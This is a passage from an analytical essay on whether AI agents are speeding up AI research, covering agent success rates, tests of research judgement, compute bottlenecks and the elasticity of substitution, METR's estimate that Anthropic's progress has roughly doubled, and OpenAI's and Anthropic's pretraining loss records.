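| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
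| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| Code for serving models | 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

If giving instructions and checking take an hour instead, the code for serving models takes 3.25 hours on average, longer than doing it by hand. Agents that often fail can therefore slow an expert down, and something like this may have happened in METR's first trial. The calculation is pessimistic because a failed attempt may still contain useful work or need only a small correction, and because a researcher can do other work while the agent runs.

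OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that its researchers chose to delegate, and those choices may have changed. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for serving models. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. This increase is about as large as the one OpenAI reported.

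The bias can also hide some of the agents' improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person partly corrects for this. But two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, especially if only one has an answer that is easy to check.

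At least some of the improvement is probably real. The length of task that agents can complete in METR's tests had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would have more than tripled between March and October, so it would be surprising if agents hadn't become better at OpenAI's tasks too.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate than OpenAI, with 76% on its most open-ended coding problems in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. The companies sort their tasks differently, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better. Anthropic also uses a copy of Claude to judge whether each session succeeded.

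In one of these open-ended problems, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two or three days. Claude could easily tell whether a fix worked because the jobs stopped crashing, but much of research gives no such clear signal.

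Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August. Similar limits apply to this estimate. The Rundown AI explains that the measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took people no time, they could get through about 1.35 times as much work overall in the same time. Supervision makes the real gain from these tasks smaller, but agents also help with much of the other work.

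### Choosing the next step

Research judgement matters most when it isn't obvious what to try or which result to trust. To test Claude models' judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better.

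Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen poorly, so another researcher of equal skill would probably have won most of the comparisons too. Anthropic therefore ran the test again on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

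The two results can be combined. Suppose researchers choose badly at one moment in five, and Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time at those moments and 20% at the others. Its suggestion is then better

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

of the time. To win more than half of all comparisons, it would need researchers to choose badly at more than two moments in three. So a researcher shouldn't follow the model at every step, but its suggestions could be valuable to someone who is stuck and can recognise a good one.

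The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But with so few moments, chance could shift each score by eight or nine points.

### Designing a series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whole series of experiments instead of single decisions. It used eight AI research problems, on topics such as choosing pre-training data and predicting people's preferences. A person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent built and ran the experiments on a single H100 chip. All the people and models used the same coding agent, so the test measured research judgement separately from programming skill.

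Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two of them tried each problem. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field. They couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, so it could use about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took an expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The interval for its efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true lead could be small.

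The test compared the best human attempt with a model's average over six attempts, which favoured people. But the limit on compute didn't include the computation models used to think, so a model could think about its next experiment for the whole five days without stopping to sleep, as a person had to.

The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends are possible because progress on a problem usually slows down as a model spends more chip time on it. If doubling the chip time improves a result by only 5%, a model that does 5% better with the same chip time can also match the old result in half the time. Its efficiency has then doubled, though its final result is only 5% better.

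TasteVal also leaves out a large part of research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition includes picking interesting problems, but they had already picked the problems and decided how to score the answers. They also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results.

### Why good experiments don't make a finished piece of research

Even a model that designs experiments well may struggle to produce a finished piece of research. In TasteVal, each experiment produces a score, so a model can quickly drop a bad idea and try another. Writing a useful research report rarely provides such feedback, so the model has to evaluate its own first draft. It may keep a weak draft or miss the most important finding.

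A model could have a high average score and still never produce a report worth publishing, if it made one serious mistake in every report. For example, a report that meets eight out of ten requirements but has the wrong main finding might score 80%, but nobody could rely on it.

In Anthropic's next-step test, models could often improve on a poor decision but seldom on a good one. So agents probably help most when a researcher has a clear goal and a reliable way to measure success, since they can then take over much of the search. They help less when the researcher is still working out what the goal should be, or whether a surprising result is real. As agents take over more of the search, these harder questions will fill more of the researcher's day and, by Amdahl's law, increasingly limit the productivity gain.

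AI may also be getting better at the part these tests leave out. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers still complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop", and they said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pre-training. We can't tell from these interviews how much Codex contributed, or how many poor ideas people had to reject.

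## Is computing power for experiments the real limit?

When agents write code faster, researchers have more ideas to test, and testing takes chips. Nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or data will help, so researchers usually train one model with the change and one without it, then compare their scores. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so they test promising ideas at several sizes. If a company had ten times as much research labour but no more chips, many of the new ideas might have to wait to be tested.

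### How much compute goes on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports about documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI made its own estimate of what the final training runs cost. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for three to five and a half months. At $2 per chip per hour, 60,000 chips would cost about $350 million over four months, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the spending on final training runs.

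Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, using their stock-market filings. Final training runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without the company's video models.

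The other 80% to 90% paid for testing ideas, but also for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Companies are willing to pay a lot for experiments. But we can't tell from these shares how much more research a company would do if its labour grew but its stock of chips didn't.

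### Ten times the labour on the same chips

The answer depends on σ, in this case the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, and the two count equally. Economists usually describe the resulting research effort as

effort = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of compute × labour, the version behind the earlier examples. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows, effort reaches these levels:

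| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Extra labour is useless when σ is near zero, but when σ is above 1, people or agents can make up for missing experiments, for instance by predicting which ones would fail.

Whether σ is 0.83 or 2 makes little difference when labour rises tenfold, but an enormous difference when it rises a thousandfold. A company could therefore gain a lot from its first agents and still run short of chips later, with little sign of the shortage in its early results.

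σ also determines whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, returns to research (r) above 1 are enough for an acceleration. If σ is exactly 1 and labour counts for half, r has to be above 2, because a doubling of labour produces only half a doubling of effort.

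### What companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. For a company that minimises its costs,

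ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys about three times as much compute per employee, so compute's share of its spending falls. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much, and the share stays the same. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much.

AI companies greatly increased their compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

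But this version treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's largest, each test needs more compute as those models grow. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the compute used in the largest training run grows a thousandfold. A test that uses a tenth of that run's compute then costs a hundred times as much as before.

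Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. Their estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If this version is right, ten times as much labour on the same chips would add almost nothing to research output.

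Both results are doubtful. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. With σ at 0.89, research effort would again have a ceiling.

The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Any constant ratio gives the same σ, so the exact fraction doesn't matter. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version has to measure, never changed in ten years. The estimate then depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices. The actual ratio can change. GPT-5's final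 training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and according to Epoch AI, this left more compute available relative to the size of training runs.

Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is correct. They also had data from only four companies and treated all labour as equally skilled, so we can't learn from their estimates what smarter researchers would add. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The disagreement is over whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

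### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Experiments would have to grow if small models revealed little about large ones. This idea gets some support from the finding that most past efficiency gains came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with the older LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

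The other large gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, a study of fairly small models led them to put too much into size. A 2022 study recommended increasing both equally. The correction hardly matters in small runs but cuts the compute needed about 3.7-fold in runs at the scale of 2023.

Together, these two changes explain 88% of the gains the study could account for, measured in doublings. In small runs, all the improvements it considered, including estimates for better data, combine to less than a 100-fold gain. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

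A company can therefore record algorithmic progress without having any new ideas. If it keeps the same transformer design and trains a larger model every year, its measured advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, but only for as long as it adds chips. A company with little compute might also reject a valuable idea because the idea shows no benefit in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

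They also offer a rival explanation for the historical pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large runs. If compute stopped growing, companies could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. We can't tell from history how well this would work, because leading companies have kept adding chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

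The factor of 350 is also less certain than the smaller ones. It relies on a very long extrapolation, because the largest models in the comparison had only 29 million adjustable values. Researchers have spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.

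### Getting more from each chip

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that automated researchers could find many ways around a shortage of chips. One is to run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized run. If better methods make tests at a ten-thousandth of full size just as reliable, it can run ten thousand.

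Past AI research suggests that small experiments can produce many useful innovations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with only eight H100 chips, or with only the total compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year, but the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Relative to those runs, these experiments have therefore shrunk by at least half every year.

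This is evidence against the assumption that experiments must keep up with the largest models. But half of the innovations may not provide half of the benefit. If most of the gains come from a few changes that matter only at large scale, a company limited to eight chips could find many small improvements and still miss most of the gains.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. They can also run twice as many agents, if the improvement applies to running models as well as training them. Labour and experiments then both double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ.

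Someone who expects a bottleneck can reply that the company will use the same efficiency gain to improve its largest models, so near-frontier experiments will need as much compute as before. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, making such experiments much scarcer, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a strong argument if experiments were already the limiting input. But if researchers were scarcer than chips for most of that time, the shortage of experiments may have started to matter only recently.

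Automated researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. On problems like those in TasteVal, the best model's judgement helped more than doubling the number of chips would have.

Davidson also judges values of σ by what they would imply. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If this applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could make software progress only five or six times as fast as today. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible, given how much such researchers could improve, and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. The manufacturing figure is a poor guide because it comes from factories whose ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. But Davidson's own range relies on intuition about hypothetical researchers.

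Even on that view, compute could eventually stop an acceleration. In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### When OpenAI moved its chips to other models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to higher-security research systems, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The restriction offers a rare view of what happens when a company suddenly can't use its chips as planned. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that the increase made up for about 85% of the decline.

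For these percentages to be consistent, the other models must already have been using about three times as many chips as Astra. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other work ready for the chips, as we would expect if compute was scarce.

This shows that OpenAI could easily move chips from one model to another, but not that labour can replace chips, because OpenAI used almost as many chips as before. We also don't know how useful the replacement work was. OpenAI was paying for the chips anyway, so even a mediocre experiment was better than leaving them idle. If progress depends on experiments with the most capable models, research could have slowed down even with just as many chips in use.

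OpenAI reports that in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of agents, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. Separating the two effects would require varying labour and compute independently.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies do this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Such an experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using agents instead. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

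Their cheapest proposal is a survey in which managers would estimate how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. A doubling is too small to reveal much about σ, because no manager can guess precisely enough to tell the possible results apart. In the formula above, twice the labour on the same chips raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2.

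With a hundred times the labour, the same three values of σ give increases of 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold. A company cannot hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it can run a hundred times as many agents. It could give many groups of agents the same problem and randomly vary how many agents and how many chips for experiments each group has. It would need to give some groups more of both, to show how much agents duplicate each other's work. Otherwise, researchers might mistake that duplication for a shortage of chips.

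The agents might also run out of good ideas, as they did on the NanoGPT speedrun. Extra agents would then add nothing, which would look the same as a σ near zero. Including groups with more chips but the same number of agents would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the extra chips didn't help either, the agents' ability would be the more likely limit.

Finally, the company would have to test the improvements on much larger models. If most of those found in small runs still worked, researchers wouldn't need near-frontier experiments for every idea, and Whitfill and Wu's second version would look much less plausible. Only a few companies have enough chips for this test, and they would have to take them from their own research.

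## Has AI progress already sped up?

If a shortage of chips tightly limited research, agents couldn't have sped up AI progress much yet. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that agents have sped it up substantially, at least at one company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

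The main measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. AECI includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. For comparison, 22 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4o from its later reasoning model o3.

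The interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the trend. When METR analysed the same data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

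METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress now runs at twice its old pace, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times, and other causes would explain the rest. METR thinks those other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

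Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

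The assessment also covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can score. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of its benchmarks that those benchmarks can measure little further improvement.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

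In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

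Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess. But nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

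In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough, but it means the filing doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

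### From total progress back to labour

Cotra estimates how much more work Anthropic's researchers must be getting done if METR is right that progress has doubled, and if AI is the reason.

If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, their pace has to triple for the overall pace to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times the old pace is enough. Cotra therefore gets a range of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

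If labour and experimental compute contribute equally and compute stays on its previous trend, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. This multiple also has to keep rising as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra guesses that it has now reached about ten.

This means each researcher does ten days of work in one calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, since they would often duplicate each other's work.

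The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table shows the labour needed for different speed-ups in total progress if algorithms previously accounted for half of that progress. The last column uses Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 for the weight on labour, instead of 0.5.

| Speed-up in total progress | Algorithmic pace needed | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
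| 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.8 | 2.6 times | 6.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |
| 3 | 5 times | 25 times | 19 times |

The figure of 1.4 for all developers would require labour not far above the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa estimates coding agents had given Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. The amount of labour needed for a figure of 3 is hard to believe.

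In the same July note, Kwa (2026) used Greenblatt's weights to calculate that doubling the pace of research takes 3.5 times the labour. The table's figure is higher, at 7.4, because Cotra applies the doubling to total progress, part of which comes from training compute.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1. At that value, a company needs nine times the labour to triple its research effort without extra compute. It needs about 12 times the labour if σ is 0.83, and about 26 times if σ is 0.7. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the effort. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, compute can't limit research as much as some economists expect.

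That conclusion would be weaker if Anthropic had also sped up the growth of its experimental compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but a company can train its models on the same budget and still run many more experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its old trend implied, it would need 4.5 times the labour instead of nine times.

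The last increase, from a range of four to nine up to ten, is probably too small. Suppose returns to research (r) are 1, efficiency used to triple every year, and doubling research effort immediately doubles the rate of discovery. After six months at double the old algorithmic pace, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been. The same percentage gain then takes 1.7 times as much effort, which requires three times as much labour, so the fourfold uplift has to become twelvefold to maintain that pace. At triple the old pace, the ninefold uplift has to become 81-fold.

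Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift close to 81. This example may overstate how quickly ideas get harder to find, or the faster pace may be too recent for that effect to have built up. Otherwise, the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate or has large causes besides AI labour.

Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to ten. The median answer in a company poll in March was four. What the new figure implies depends on how people misjudge their own speed. A 12-fold uplift means that work takes 8% of the time it would take without AI. If people underestimate that share by 40 percentage points, as they did in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift is only 2.1. If they underestimate it by the same proportion as in the trial, the true uplift is about 8. By Cotra's method, and ignoring the growing difficulty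 of research, total progress would be 1.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.9 times as fast in the second, so the same reported uplift is consistent with almost no acceleration or with METR's full estimate.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining records

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Companies usually keep their models' losses secret, but in November OpenAI published the figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

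In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on the analysis.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are gaining ability seven times as fast. The ECI shows no comparable acceleration, and loss leaves out whatever a model learns later. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) give figures that show how far the two measures can diverge:

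| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, reinforcement learning added 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. METR researchers have since hypothesized another reason for the mismatch. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss.

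OpenAI's earlier pace was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from the delayed research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI could also have had spare compute for larger training runs once pretraining worked again.

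Averaging over the slow years and the fast ones gives a rough idea of how much this matters. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times the earlier trend instead of seven times, and the earlier trend includes some of the slow years. A backlog of human research could therefore explain most of the sudden change. AI could still have helped, since agents may have done much of the work to get the delayed ideas into a model.

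The measurements may also be partly at fault. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI began splitting text into tokens differently with GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons with older models. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

Anthropic's record shows a milder acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) includes the company's own loss curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November it had reached 0.225 in an unreleased model, a fall of about 0.043 a year, which is about twice as fast. Part of this speed-up may come from how the models are dated, since an unreleased model appears on the chart sooner after its training than a released one does. OpenAI's and Anthropic's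 losses aren't comparable, because each company tests on its own text.

The same release includes index scores for three unreleased Claude models, which rose 10.5 points in three months, from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. The same gain took eight months in 2024 and 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three models are too few for a reliable trend, especially if the last one is larger than the others, but the November model dates from after METR's visit and its score fits the faster pace.

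### Little sign of a second acceleration elsewhere

METR's time horizons also show faster progress than a few years ago, but the change came earlier. In an update on 20 November 2026, METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, down from about seven months between 2019 and 2025. But *METR Time Horizons* had already discussed a doubling time of 3.5 months by March 2026. If AI had sharply accelerated progress across the industry since then, the doubling time should have shortened. The comparison is rough because METR had to add harder tasks as the old ones became too easy for models.

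In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

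This is useful evidence because DeepMind has an enormous research budget and uses AI heavily. If writing most of a company's code with AI were enough to double its pace, DeepMind should have noticed. Anthropic may have sped up because its agents do more of the work without help, or for some other reason.

However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI is helping to build its successors, which can happen without any change in the overall pace of progress. For example, AI would be a major factor in steady progress if it only replaced growth that used to come from hiring.

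### Other reasons Anthropic might have sped up

Larger training runs are an obvious alternative to AI labour as an explanation for faster progress. METR rejects this explanation, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats METR's confidence on this point as one of the main findings. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has since said that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, often far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more computation to train.

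In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times as large. On Anthropic's index, it represented roughly six months of progress in two months. An unusually large model can produce a one-time jump like this, after which progress returns to its old rate.

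Scores for released models alone would fit that story, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models don't fit it, because they keep improving faster than the old trend after the jump. Adding them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. By Cotra's method, that would require about five times as much labour instead of nine. A jump plus a change of slope seems to describe the data better than a single doubling, though with so few models several other curves would fit just as well.

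Anthropic may also have been catching up. ECI scores for the best models from any company began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

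This explanation accounts for the timing and for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers, but it explains the loss curve less well. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining, so it shouldn't make pretraining loss fall faster, yet Anthropic's pretraining loss has been falling about twice as fast since April. Something must have improved pretraining too. Copying rivals also can't explain gains beyond what those rivals have achieved, and Anthropic's November model scores about ten points above GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's only in their public versions.

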